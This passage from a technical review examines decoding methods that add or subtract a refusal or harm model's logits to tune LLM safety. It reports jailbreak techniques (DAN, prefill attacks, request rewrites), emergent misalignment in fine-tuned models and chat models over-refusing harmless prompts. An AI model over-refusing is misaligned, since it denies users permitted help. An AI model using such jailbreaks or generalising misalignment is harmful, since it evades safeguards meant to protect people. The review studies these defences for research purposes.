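Otherwise the sign is minus. The idea is that the model is already very likely to refuse a malicious request, so the refusal prompt changes little. When a request only sounds dangerous, refusal is less certain, and the two runs differ more. The program makes this adjustment only for the first ten tokens, because the opening words largely determine whether a reply is a refusal. The model then continues normally.

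In one example, a user asks Qwen3 8B how to kill someone in Call of Duty. The model's most likely first token is "I", at 60.8%, which leads to "I'm sorry", while "Kill" has a probability of 0.87%. Subtracting the refusal distribution raises "Kill" to about 90%, and the model then explains that killing is a core part of the game.

This example also shows why Qi and colleagues loosened the plausibility mask's cutoff from the usual tenth of the top probability to a hundredth. The usual cutoff would have removed "Kill" before the correction was applied. When they removed the mask entirely, the models often produced broken text, such as "Airort delays K" in answer to a question about killing time at the airport.

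### A constant correction moves both refusal rates

Qi and colleagues tested AdaCD on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. They also tried versions that always added or always subtracted the refusal distribution, with everything else unchanged. The harmless requests came from XSTest, OR-Bench and OKTest, and the malicious ones from XSTest and two collections of harmful instructions. The table gives averages over the three models, with each test counting equally.

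| Method | Harmless requests refused | Malicious requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 29.5% | 99.5% |
| Always add refusal | 48.0% | 99.9% |
| Always subtract refusal | 14.8% | 97.5% |
| AdaCD | 19.2% | 99.6% |
| SelfCD | 21.7% | 93.1% |

Always adding refusal made the models refuse nearly half of the harmless requests, and it hardly improved safety because the models already refused almost all malicious requests. Always subtracting refusal halved the false refusals, but the share of malicious requests that the models did not refuse rose from 0.5% to 2.5%. AdaCD kept about 70% of the reduction in false refusals without this loss of safety.

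Any constant correction along the refusal direction has this problem, because it pushes the same tokens up or down whether or not a request is harmful. Changing its strength can reduce one of the two errors, but not both. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar link during training, where three models taught to refuse toxic prompts also began to refuse more harmless prompts that sounded toxic. The paper attributes this to the models treating the two kinds of prompt as very similar, so that training on one also changes the response to the other.

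The constant corrections would probably have done worse without the plausibility mask, which blocks some of them. If a model strongly favors answering, refusal tokens fall below the mask's cutoff, so adding refusal can't select them. Likewise, if it strongly favors refusing, subtracting refusal can't select the tokens that would begin an answer. This may be why always subtracting refusal still left 97.5% of malicious requests refused, while SelfCD, which has no mask, left only 93.1% refused.

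A correction based on harm isn't necessarily constant in this sense. SafeAligner's correction, for example, was probably small on ordinary questions, though it may not be small on questions that merely sound dangerous. Qi and colleagues classify ROSE as a method that makes refusal more likely on every request. This seems roughly right for the first few tokens, where the main difference between a safe assistant and a harmful one is whether it refuses. If so, ROSE probably increases false refusals too.

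### Confidence as a substitute for harm

AdaCD's switch measures how confidently a model already refuses rather than how harmful a request is, and the ablations support this reading. On OR-Bench, Llama 3 refused 67% of harmless requests without correction and 31% with AdaCD. When Qi and colleagues removed the confidence condition, leaving only the agreement condition, refusals rose back to 65%. Llama 3's mistaken refusals of these questions probably begin with the same word as its justified ones, so the first word can't distinguish them. Removing the agreement condition instead raised refusals only to 36% on OR-Bench, but from 1.6% to 7.6% on XSTest.

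AdaCD could make a well-trained model less overcautious, but it couldn't make an unsafe model safe. It relies on the model's confidence, which is a useful signal only if the model is usually right. If a model confidently treats a harmless question as dangerous, AdaCD strengthens its refusal. With AdaCD, Gemma 2 still refused 63% of OR-Bench's harmless questions, down from 79% without it. If an attacker disguises a malicious request so that the model is inclined to help, the two runs disagree and AdaCD subtracts refusal, pushing the model further toward helping. The study's malicious requests don't test this case well, because the uncorrected models already refused nearly all of them.

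The wording of the refusal prompt also affects the rate of false refusals. On Qwen3, "Please refuse to answer me!" reduced it from 14.8% to 7.9%. A prompt that asked the model to put safety before helpfulness reduced it to 9.6%, and one that asked for an equal balance reduced it to 11.8%. The blunt prompt probably works better because it changes little besides refusal, so subtracting its effect removes less of the rest of the answer.

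### The cost of always subtracting refusal

SelfCD did worse in the same study than in the original one. It refused fewer harmless requests than the uncorrected models did, but the share of malicious requests that weren't refused rose from 0.5% to 6.9%. The two studies agree more closely on XSTest's dangerous questions, which Shi and colleagues had also used. SelfCD still refused 98% to 99% of them. Refusals fell more on the other two collections, from at least 99% to between 85% and 90% on the smaller one. The claim that SelfCD has almost no effect on safety therefore seems to hold for XSTest but not for malicious requests in general.

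Some of those unrefused requests may have produced broken text instead of usable instructions, since SelfCD corrects every token and has no mask to block junk tokens. Its answers to ordinary open-ended questions also got worse, based on GPT-4's ratings of several qualities out of 5.

| Quality | No correction | SelfCD | AdaCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4.75 | 3.63 | 4.78 |
| Depth | 3.88 | 2.74 | 3.83 |
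| Clarity | 4.85 | 4.26 | 4.88 |
| Factuality | 4.50 | 4.45 | 4.49 |
| Engagement | 4.19 | 4.33 | 4.47 |

SelfCD lowered helpfulness by more than a point, even though it was designed to make models more helpful. AdaCD avoided this drop, probably because it acts only on the first ten tokens and uses a mask.

### Dialects and identity groups in early language models

When a model only continues text, over-suppression can instead make it worse at writing in certain dialects or about certain groups of people.

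In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four methods on GPT-2 Medium: further training on nontoxic text, PPLM, GeDi, and generating ten continuations and keeping the least toxic. None of them subtracts an anti-expert's logits, though GeDi does something similar.

The researchers measured each model's perplexity on three sets of harmless tweets: tweets in African American English, the same messages in what they call White-Aligned English, and tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Detoxification raised perplexity on all three sets, but by much more on the African American English tweets and the tweets that mentioned identities. PPLM, for example, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned identities.

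Stronger detoxification widened the gap in perplexity between African American English and White-Aligned English. Without detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English. With GeDi at its strongest tested setting, it was nearly 400 times as high. The second ratio exaggerates the difference a reader would notice, because perplexity rises sharply when a model gives a few words in a tweet almost no probability.

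Human raters also compared the methods' continuations of 50 openings in each dialect with those from ordinary GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity but produced worse text after openings in African American English. Raters preferred GeDi's text for staying on topic half as often after those openings as after the White-Aligned ones. One opening in African American English described confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman, and GeDi continued it with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

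The bias comes from the training labels. Xu and colleagues point out that annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse, and that many toxic comments target minorities, so those groups' names appear unusually often in toxic text. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a study in which models trained on common hate-speech collections were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Annotators were less likely to label these tweets offensive when the researchers told them which dialect a tweet was probably in.

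An anti-expert trained on such labels would learn the same associations. Xu and colleagues used the Civil Comments collection, and Liu and colleagues trained their 2021 expert and anti-expert on comments from the same collection. A matched expert wouldn't remove this bias, because identity words are more common in the toxic comments than in the clean ones. Suppose "gay" is twice as likely under the anti-expert as under the expert. At a strength of 2, the correction divides its probability by four relative to a neutral word, even in a sentence about a wedding. The published toxicity results for the pair don't show how large this effect was.

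### When the toxicity score has the same bias

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found similar losses in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They tested three methods, none of them subtractive: removing toxic documents from the training data, filtering the model's output, and PPLM. Before any filtering, the model predicted sentences about actresses and actors equally well. Training on filtered data made it worse at both, especially sentences about actresses. Among the ethnic groups they tested, its predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans. They also worsened more for African American English than for White-Aligned English.

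Their comparison of automatic scores with human ratings matters more for subtraction because it affects how to interpret the experiments in which subtraction reduced toxicity. After strong detoxification, Perspective API still scored some text as very likely to be toxic, but human raters judged most of that text harmless. With the strictest filtering of the training data, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

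The same thing happened with dialect. The most heavily filtered model had a toxicity probability of 0.22 after openings in African American English, compared with 0.14 after openings in White-Aligned English. Human raters found very little toxicity in either case and no clear difference.

A method that stops a model from writing about gay people will therefore lower the model's automatic toxicity score, even if everything it would have written was harmless. This may explain some of the reduction that Liu and colleagues measured. It can't explain all of it, since their human raters also found the corrected text less toxic, but Liu and colleagues did not test dialects or identity terms separately.

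### Harmless mentions in recent chat models

Recent chat models show some of the same biases without any subtraction. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos, compared with 8.6% of all harmless prompts. In one case, the older Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its reply might seem discriminatory.

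*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused neutral prompts 169 times in English and never in Swahili. More than 60% of the refusals involved race or ethnicity. Google's Gemini refused none of the prompts in either language, so such refusals are avoidable.

Dialect can also affect whether a model refuses. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused 5.46% of prompts in African American English and 2.85% of those in standard English, even after training intended to make it treat the two alike.

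None of these studies tested subtraction, and apparently no one has measured how it affects modern chat models' treatment of different dialects and identity groups. It could widen the gap between dialects. If a constant correction tripled the odds of refusal for every prompt, those last two rates would rise to about 15% and 8%, and the gap would grow from less than 3 percentage points to nearly 7.

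## Tests on harms the anti-expert was not trained on

An anti-expert can lower a token's probability only if it assigns the token a higher probability than the model it is compared with, which may be a separate expert or the base model itself. Suppose a developer fine-tunes one copy of a model on insults and another on polite comments. The copies will assign different probabilities to insults, but on investment fraud both may still predict roughly what the original model did, so the difference between them will be close to zero.

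The difference can also be large for reasons unrelated to harm. *Divergence Decoding* (Merchant and Levy, 2026) uses subtraction for "unlearning", which aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain documents. In one experiment, the documents to keep outnumbered those to forget by about nine to one. Merchant and Levy avoided training one helper model on each set because the contrast would then have reflected the sizes of the sets and the course of fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues' 2021 pair of models was trained on clean and toxic comments with almost the same imbalance. The toxicity signal is probably strong enough to outweigh these effects on familiar insults, but they may account for most of the contrast on an unfamiliar harm.

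Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025), in *UCD*, give an exact condition for success. Let the "clean" model be the one that developers would have obtained by training the base model without the unwanted data. Subtraction reproduces it if, for every token,

log anti-expert − log expert = m × (log base − log clean)

with the same number m throughout, and if alpha is 1/m. The pair may be smaller and weaker than the base model, as long as it is weaker by a constant factor. The trouble comes when m differs between harms. If a pair has an m of 1 for insults and 0.25 for threats, insults need a strength of 1 and threats need 4. For a harm that the pair doesn't register at all, m is zero and no strength is enough.

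### Hate speech without slurs

Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, tested the 2021 method on a less familiar kind of abuse. They attached the original small expert and anti-expert to GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) and generated one continuation for each opening. They counted an output as safe if Perspective API scored it below 0.5.

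Some openings came from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of fragments of ordinary web text. The others came from ToxiGen, a set of 274,000 machine-written statements about 13 minority groups that avoid slurs and often sound polite. A typical example is the claim that most members of a group are poor because they don't value education. None of the words in that claim is abusive, so an anti-expert trained on openly toxic comments may not assign any of them unusually high probability.

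| | Uncorrected, RealToxicityPrompts | Corrected, RealToxicityPrompts | Corrected, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe outputs | 95.8% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Strength | none | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Maximum new tokens | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Repetition penalty | none listed | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Surana and colleagues conclude that the method is brittle against implicit hate. They may be right, but their experiment can't establish this, mainly because they report no result for uncorrected GPT-2 on ToxiGen. If the uncorrected model would have produced toxic text 15% of the time, the correction removed nine-tenths of it, but if the rate would have been 1.5%, the correction did nothing.

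The two sets also differ in ways other than how openly they express hate. ToxiGen's openings are meant to draw out hateful text, whereas most of those in RealToxicityPrompts are harmless, and subtraction tends to be weaker when the text is already becoming harmful. The ToxiGen outputs were also longer, which gave toxic text more chances to appear. The researchers used only part of each dataset and don't give the number of openings, so it is hard to rule out chance. With 200 outputs per set, for example, 1.5% would be three outputs. If three failures were spread at random over two equal sets, all three would be in the ToxiGen set about one time in eight.

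The 98.5% figure may instead be too high because of the classifier. Surana and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective API may struggle with implicit hate, and the failures they describe include stereotypes presented as statistics and compliments that carry an insult. The classifier probably missed other outputs like these, so the true share of harmful outputs could be well above 1.5%.

The perfect score on RealToxicityPrompts also needs some caution because it comes from a single attempt at each opening, which would miss most of the failures that Liu and colleagues found in 25 attempts. Surana and colleagues had to reduce the strength from 2.0 to 1.5 and add a repetition penalty because the text was repeating itself. They list that penalty only for the corrected model, so it may account for some of the difference from the uncorrected one. They don't report perplexity or diversity, so it's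 unclear how readable the corrected model's text was.

They also found that each ToxiGen output took 3.2 seconds on average, compared with 2.0 seconds for RealToxicityPrompts. Output length explains most of the increase, since producing 30 tokens instead of 20 should take about 3.0 seconds. They interpreted the increase as the method doing more work on difficult openings, but the program does the same arithmetic for every token, whatever the opening.

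### New targets and new languages

Better evidence of transfer comes from tests that change the target of the abuse. In *Goodtriever*, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) sorted toxic comments into five subjects, with between 1,284 and 2,389 comments on each. They trained anti-experts on one subject at a time and kept the clean expert fixed. With each new subject, they retrained one anti-expert on all the comments collected so far and continued training another on the new comments alone. They then had GPT-2 Large continue 200 toxic comments on each subject. The table gives average maximum toxicity at the end of training, and the result for an anti-expert trained on the full comment collection.

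| Subject of the comments | Uncorrected | One subject after another | All five together | Full collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Muslims | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Race | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| LGBTQ people | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Christians | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

In the version trained on one subject after another, the overall score fell from 0.63 to 0.46, and Pozzobon and colleagues report that adding subjects did not improve it. Most of the drop must therefore have already been present after training on the first subject. One subject out of five can't account for a drop that large, so training on one subject also reduced abuse of the others. The researchers saw a similar effect in the version trained on everything, where adding one subject changed the results for the rest.

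With their own system, Goodtriever, toxicity on a subject instead fell mainly when the researchers added examples of that subject. Goodtriever replaces the expert and anti-expert with two stores of example text. At each step, it looks up the passages most similar to the text so far and bases its predictions on the words that followed them. Fine-tuning a model seems to spread the effect to other subjects more than looking up examples does. However, all five subjects consist of abusive comments from the same collection, which presumably share a lot of vocabulary, so they differ from each other much less than insults differ from fraud.

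Text in a new language shares little vocabulary with the training comments. Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *From One to Many*, applied both methods to mGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters that covers 61 languages. When they trained the expert and anti-expert only on English comments, average maximum toxicity in Italian, French, Portuguese, Spanish and Russian fell by a total of 0.28, or about 0.06 per language. Training on comments in all six languages reduced the average from 0.37 to 0.27, so English-only training achieved a little over half that reduction in the other five languages. Training only on French gave a total reduction of 0.26 across the other five. The lookup method transferred less, with total reductions of 0.09 from English and 0.19 from French.

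This is the clearest evidence that an anti-expert can learn something more general than a list of bad words. A multilingual model probably represents an insult in similar ways across languages, so fine-tuning on one language affects the others. But good training data still mattered. In Arabic, Hindi and Korean, a pair trained on translations of the same comments into every language reduced toxicity by only about 12%. Using different comments for each language increased the reduction to 43%, perhaps because the pair was then trained on a wider range of abuse. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) calls the supply of high-quality multilingual experts a bottleneck.

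The measurements are rough because Perspective API scores languages differently. When Pozzobon and colleagues translated 50 hateful English sentences into Portuguese, 34 received higher toxicity scores, although the meaning was the same. They compared each language with its own uncorrected baseline, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Removing knowledge

Dangerous factual instructions are a harder case, since they may contain no hostile language. Suriyakumar and colleagues mention bioweapon instructions as a reason to remove knowledge from models, but they tested their method on invented authors and BBC news. They used Llama 2 models, with 7 billion parameters for the helpers and 13 billion for the base. In the main test, the base model had been trained on facts about 200 fictional authors, and subtraction had to remove its knowledge of some of them. When the method had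 to remove 10 authors, a statistical test could not distinguish the result from a model that had never been trained on them. On the news articles, the corrected model scored 36.4 on questions about the removed articles and 43.9 on questions about the others. A model retrained without the removed articles scored 38.1 and 46.2.

So subtraction can suppress specific facts and leave similar ones mostly intact. This is useful for unlearning but a drawback for harm reduction, because a developer who subtracts the instructions for one poison wants to suppress the instructions for other poisons too.

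How far the effect spreads may depend on what the added model was trained on. Merchant and Levy randomly divided the dog classes in an image collection into two halves, then subtracted a model trained on one half and added a model trained on the other. At a strength of 1, another AI model's average confidence that an image showed the requested class fell from 97% to 20% for the subtracted half but stayed at 96% for the other half. The added model had trained on those dogs, so it preserved them. In a harm-subtraction system, the expert trains on clean text and does nothing to preserve other harmful behavior, so the effect could spread more widely, though the dog experiment can't show how far.

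Subtraction also seems to need capable helper models to work beyond the wording of the training text. Merchant and Levy tried replacing their helpers with trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. The trigram models worked well on some questions that closely resembled the training text, but failed almost completely on the more complex questions about the fictional authors. Merchant and Levy suggest that a helper trained on toxic content could reduce toxicity, but they did not test this.

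### Dangerous requests and harmful actions

No published study appears to have trained an anti-expert on one category of dangerous request, such as fraud, and then tested the subtraction on another, such as weapons. SafeAligner and Adversarial Contrastive Decoding reduced harmful answers to requests that were not in their training data. But a varied training set may already contain similar requests, so these results aren't evidence that the subtraction works on new categories.

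A proper test could use existing datasets. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* uses two collections of harmful requests divided into 11 categories, one with 330 requests and the other with about 550. A developer could leave some categories out of the harm model's training and test on those separately. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) uses this design for ordinary fine-tuning. It trains models toward good behavior in a narrow area, such as harassment, and tests them on categories left out of training, such as chemical and biological harm.

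Ordinary safety training also has trouble with unfamiliar harms, so subtraction shouldn't be expected to handle them perfectly. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that, after preference training, the harmful response rate was 29.7% for categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data and 16.5% for more common ones. Malware and cyberattacks made up 2.1% of the data and had a rate of 24.2%, while hate, harassment and violence made up 27.4% and had a rate of 7.1%. Other factors matter too, since illegal activity was also common in the data but still had a rate of 21.6%. A different training schedule narrowed the gap between rare and common categories, reducing their rates to 7.5% and 4.4%.

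Another way to cover many harms is to subtract a model that was not trained to produce any particular harm. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) penalizes tokens that the original pretrained model favors over its safety-trained version. The test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and "prefill" attacks, in which the attacker writes the beginning of a harmful answer and the model continues it. The penalty reduced the attacks' success rate from 47.5% to 0.2% and maintained performance on tests of general usefulness.

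This is a very large effect, and it needed no collection of harmful text. The method gets its information from the safety training, because the two versions differ in that training. It can strengthen what the training taught about any category of harm, but it can't help with a harm that the training did not affect.

Agents, which are models that take actions such as running commands or sending email, pose a different problem because many of their actions are harmful only in context. Deleting a folder is routine if it contains temporary files and disastrous if it contains the only copy of a customer's records, yet the two commands may differ only in the folder's name. Training an anti-expert on abusive comments gives it no basis for rating either command higher than its counterpart does, while subtracting one trained on destructive commands might suppress both. To distinguish the commands,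 the anti-expert would have to use the earlier steps of the task about as well as the base model does, and those steps may be long and complicated.

There appear to be no published tests of subtraction on agent actions of this kind. *CARE* subtracts an uncensored chat model but tests only written answers. It is therefore unclear whether subtracting a chat model would also reduce harmful actions by agents, which are now a major use of language models.

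### The case for broad transfer

The best reason to expect broad transfer is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in general. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to write code with security holes. The models then gave toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, did not have this effect, so the effect seems to depend on the harmful character of the training examples and not only on their subject.

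If an anti-expert generalizes in the same way, it could assign high probabilities to kinds of harmful text it was not trained on. Even a partial shift toward such text could help. In a hypothetical example, the first token of a reply determines whether the reply is harmful, and the base model gives the harmful token a probability of 5%. The program subtracts the anti-expert's logits at a strength of 1, with the base model as the counterpart.

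| Type of harm | Anti-expert's probability | Probability after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 95% | 0.015% |
| New, with partial transfer | 28% | 0.7% |
| New, with no transfer | 5% | 5% |

Partial transfer is much less effective than direct training, but it still makes the harmful reply about seven times less likely.

Later studies looked for the cause in models' internal activations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared GPT-4o's activations before and after harmful fine-tuning and found features associated with particular personas. Suppressing them made the misaligned models behave better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) removed a small set of directions from a model's activations throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned responses fell from 27.7% to zero, and responses became more coherent. Adding the same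 directions to an unmodified model produced broad misalignment.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) tested whether restraining one set of features reduces emergent misalignment across several kinds of harmful training. In six areas, misalignment fell by up to 95%, and the models did no worse at the tasks they were learning. This supports the idea that different kinds of bad behavior have a common cause. However, the misalignment returned after long enough fine-tuning, apparently through other features or layers.

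A single harmful example can be enough to affect a model's answers on unrelated topics. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* describes an experiment on a coding model with 14 billion parameters. The experiment used a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's activations, chosen to make the model produce one piece of malicious code. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model mentioned surveillance in 27 of 100 answers with one such vector, and in none without steering.

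But the same experiment also gives reasons for doubt. Vectors made from different pieces of malicious code were only moderately similar, with a median cosine similarity of 0.27, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Their median similarity to a vector that made the model talk about killing humans was about 0.10. At high strengths, the answers turned to hacking and computer code, the narrow subject of the training example, instead of simply showing more general misbehavior. If subtraction works the same way, raising alpha to catch more unfamiliar harms could mainly suppress more of the familiar one, along with harmless text on the same subject.

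The malicious-code vectors also often made the model refuse to answer, so the experiment used a second vector to prevent refusals. An anti-expert that refused unfamiliar dangerous requests would cause the same problem as a chat model that refuses to play a harmful role.

Nobody appears to have tested whether subtracting the logits of an emergently misaligned model reduces harms that model was not trained on. The experiments above changed activations, and most tried to prevent or undo misalignment that the researchers had caused by fine-tuning. An ordinary chat model may answer a dangerous request for other reasons, such as failing to detect that the request is dangerous.

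A fairly simple direct test would be to fine-tune one copy of a chat model on insecure code and another on secure code, then apply the difference between them to a third, unmodified copy. Taking the difference should cancel most of what both copies learned about programming. If harmful answers about weapons, fraud and harassment then became less common, and harmless answers stayed the same, the anti-expert would have transferred to harms it was not trained on. The copies should probably be large, because Betley and colleagues found the strongest effects in GPT-4o and a coding model with 32 billion parameters, and a smaller anti-expert may generalize less.

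## Experiments that subtract only when harm is likely

In theory, the strength of the correction should equal the odds that the text will be harmful, which are close to zero in most conversations. Several research groups have tried to approximate this by varying the strength or by switching the correction on only when needed. Some systems trigger the correction using the probabilities from the models being combined, while others use a separate classifier trained to recognize harm.

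### Correcting only the tokens that the anti-expert favors

Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, describe a notation for combining models with arithmetic. One of their examples is a model prompted to write like a child, minus 0.6 times the same model prompted to write like an adult. The notation includes a union operator, which takes the higher of two models' scores for each token. To reduce toxicity, they subtract the union of the base model and the anti-expert:

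corrected score = [log base − lambda × max(log base, log anti-expert)] / (1 − lambda)

If the anti-expert gives a token a lower probability than the base model does, the maximum is the base model's score, and the formula returns that score unchanged. If the anti-expert's probability is higher, the formula becomes the standard rule without a separate expert, with an alpha of lambda / (1 − lambda). Subtraction can therefore lower a token's score but never raise it, so junk tokens keep the low scores the base model gave them.

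The table applies the operator to the earlier four-token example. All figures are percentages.

| Token | Base model | Anti-expert | Ordinary subtraction, alpha = 2 | Union, alpha = 2 | Union, alpha = 24 | Exact removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 60.0 | 25.0 | 25.5 | 83.4 | 99.8 | 83.3 |
| Harmful | 30.0 | 60.0 | 0.6 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Neutral | 9.9 | 15.0 | 0.3 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 |
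| Junk | 0.1 | 0.001 | 73.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With an alpha of 2, the union operator comes very close to exact removal, but this is partly a coincidence, because exact removal depends on how much of the base model's text is harmful, which is 40% in this example. If only 5% were harmful, exact removal would leave the harmful token at 28.4%, while the union operator would still cut it to 10.4%. The operator also acts in harmless contexts, because it tests whether the anti-expert gives a token a higher probability than the base model does, not whether the text is likely to be harmful. In the recipe example, "sugar" meets this test, so the operator would raise "salt" from 80% to 96%.

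Dekoninck and colleagues had three models reply to 2,000 toxic messages from a 4chan forum. Each model's anti-expert was the same model conditioned to be toxic. They compared the union operator with PreAdd, an earlier method that subtracts the anti-expert's scores for every token at a constant strength. PreAdd's setting of 0.6 is equivalent to an alpha of 1.5, and the union operator's lambda of 0.96 is equivalent to an alpha of 24. Each cell gives the toxicity score, then the perplexity.

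| Method | Llama-2-13B | Pythia-12B | MPT-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.288, 13.46 | 0.264, 22.90 | 0.269, 19.77 |
| PreAdd | 0.208, 12.73 | 0.183, 32.38 | 0.190, 23.07 |
| Union, lambda = 0.96 | 0.201, 11.08 | 0.170, 22.87 | 0.193, 19.67 |
| Union, lambda = 0.99 | 0.186, 12.05 | 0.171, 26.16 | 0.188, 24.15 |

The union operator's main advantage is fluency. On Pythia, PreAdd raised perplexity by more than 40%, while the union operator at 0.96 left it almost unchanged. The differences in toxicity are small, and on MPT the union operator at 0.96 did slightly worse. When GPT-4 compared the replies for toxicity and relevance, the union operator won about 40% of the time, PreAdd won 32% to 38% of the time, and the rest were draws.

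The experiment also tested FUDGE, which is close to the exclusion formula. It multiplies the probability of each likely token by a classifier's estimate that the text is clean. On Llama 2, FUDGE reduced toxicity only to 0.234, a smaller reduction than either kind of subtraction achieved. The formula is correct in theory, but the classifier has to score an unfinished reply, which may not contain any sign of toxicity yet. Adding the classifier to the union operator worked better than either alone, and brought toxicity on Llama 2 down to 0.172 with a perplexity of 11.40.

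In *SAFEINFER*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues applied the union operator to chat models. Their anti-expert is the model described earlier, which was fine-tuned on harmful answers. Before subtracting it, their system shifts the chat model's internal activations in a direction computed from examples of safe answers. They tested the two steps separately and together. The table shows the share of harmful responses, averaged over six collections of harmful requests.

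| Method | Llama 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 29.6% | 58.9% |
| SelfCD | 8.5% | 41.6% |
| Activation shift alone | 20.4% | 55.5% |
| Union subtraction alone | 4.3% | 34.9% |
| Both steps (SafeInfer) | 3.1% | 31.7% |

Subtraction accounts for most of the improvement. SelfCD is the closest to a constant baseline, although Shi and colleagues designed it to make models refuse less often. Banerjee and colleagues describe it as amplifying the effect of a safety prompt, so they may have used it in the opposite direction. SelfCD also gets its scores from a prompt instead of a harm model, so the comparison can't show how much the union operator contributed.

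The correction also left many harmful answers in some cases. Mistral still gave harmful answers to about a third of the requests. When Banerjee and colleagues rewrote the requests in one collection in an "instruction-centric" form, which tends to get around safety training, Llama 2's rate of harmful answers with union subtraction alone rose from 8.9% to 28.3%.

### Setting the strength from two small models

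Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SecDecoding*, vary the strength at every token. They take a small chat model and fine-tune a copy of it on 36 harmful requests paired with refusals and 18 harmless requests paired with the small model's own answers. The harmless examples keep the two models' predictions similar on ordinary requests. At each step, the program adds the difference between their logits to those of a much larger model:

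corrected logits = large model + alpha × (fine-tuned small model − original small model)

The strength depends on how much the small models disagree:

alpha = 10 × (1 − e^(−10d)) × e^(−0.05(t − 1))

Here t is the token's position in the response. To find the disagreement d, the program adds up the differences between the two models' probabilities for a list of "safety tokens", such as "Sorry" and "cannot", ignoring tokens to which both models assign very low probabilities. For the first token, a disagreement of 0.01 gives a strength of about 1, 0.1 gives 6.3, and 0.5 gives 9.9. If the disagreement stays the same, the strength halves about every 14 tokens.

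The formula reacts to small disagreements between the two models, which can contain a useful signal even when neither model would refuse. Wang and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model's probability of producing refusal words had risen even when it still complied with a harmful request. But the list of safety tokens also includes the comma and common words such as "with" and "your", so a disagreement about ordinary wording can trigger the correction.

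For comparison, they used SafeDecoding (2024), which fine-tunes a copy of the large model to refuse harmful requests and uses it to adjust only the first few tokens. They adjusted the first four tokens with a constant strength of 3. The table gives the jailbreak success rate, averaged over seven kinds of jailbreak. All the models except Qwen2-7B were "uncensored" versions.

| Model | No defense | SafeDecoding | SecDecoding |
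|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 68% | 13% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 63% | 3% | 3% |
| Qwen2-72B | 88% | 79% | 8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90% | 71% | 12% |

Answers to ordinary questions suffered much less from SecDecoding. On a scale of 1 to 5, Qwen2-7B's average quality was 4.34 without a defense, 4.32 with SecDecoding and 3.92 with SafeDecoding. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 4.36, 4.20 and 2.74. (The paper prints an average of 3.795 for SecDecoding on Llama 3, but the five ratings it lists average 4.20.)

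Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDecoding's lower quality to its fixed strength. This may be part of the reason, but they also say they did little to tune its training. With SafeDecoding, Llama 3 8B scored 23.4% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. This suggests that fine-tuning had damaged the expert. A better test would use SecDecoding's own pair of small models at a constant strength, but the main comparisons don't include that test.

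SecDecoding also lowered Llama 3's scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The 8B version fell from 51.9% to 43.2% and the 70B version from 66.2% to 54.4%. The Qwen models lost less than 3 points.

The safety results are probably somewhat too favorable. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the response contained a phrase from a list of refusals, and that list overlaps heavily with the safety tokens that set the strength of the subtraction. They also stopped each response after 32 tokens, so a model that apologized and then complied would be counted as refusing. DAN, an attack that tells the model to play an unrestricted character, still succeeded 28% to 44% of the time with SecDecoding.

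For Qwen2, SecDecoding subtracts an ordinary small chat model, mainly to cancel everything that the fine-tuned copy learned besides refusing. The subtracted model isn't really a model of harm, so SecDecoding is better evidence for adding refusals when they are needed than for subtracting harm.

### Subtracting after a guard model detects harm

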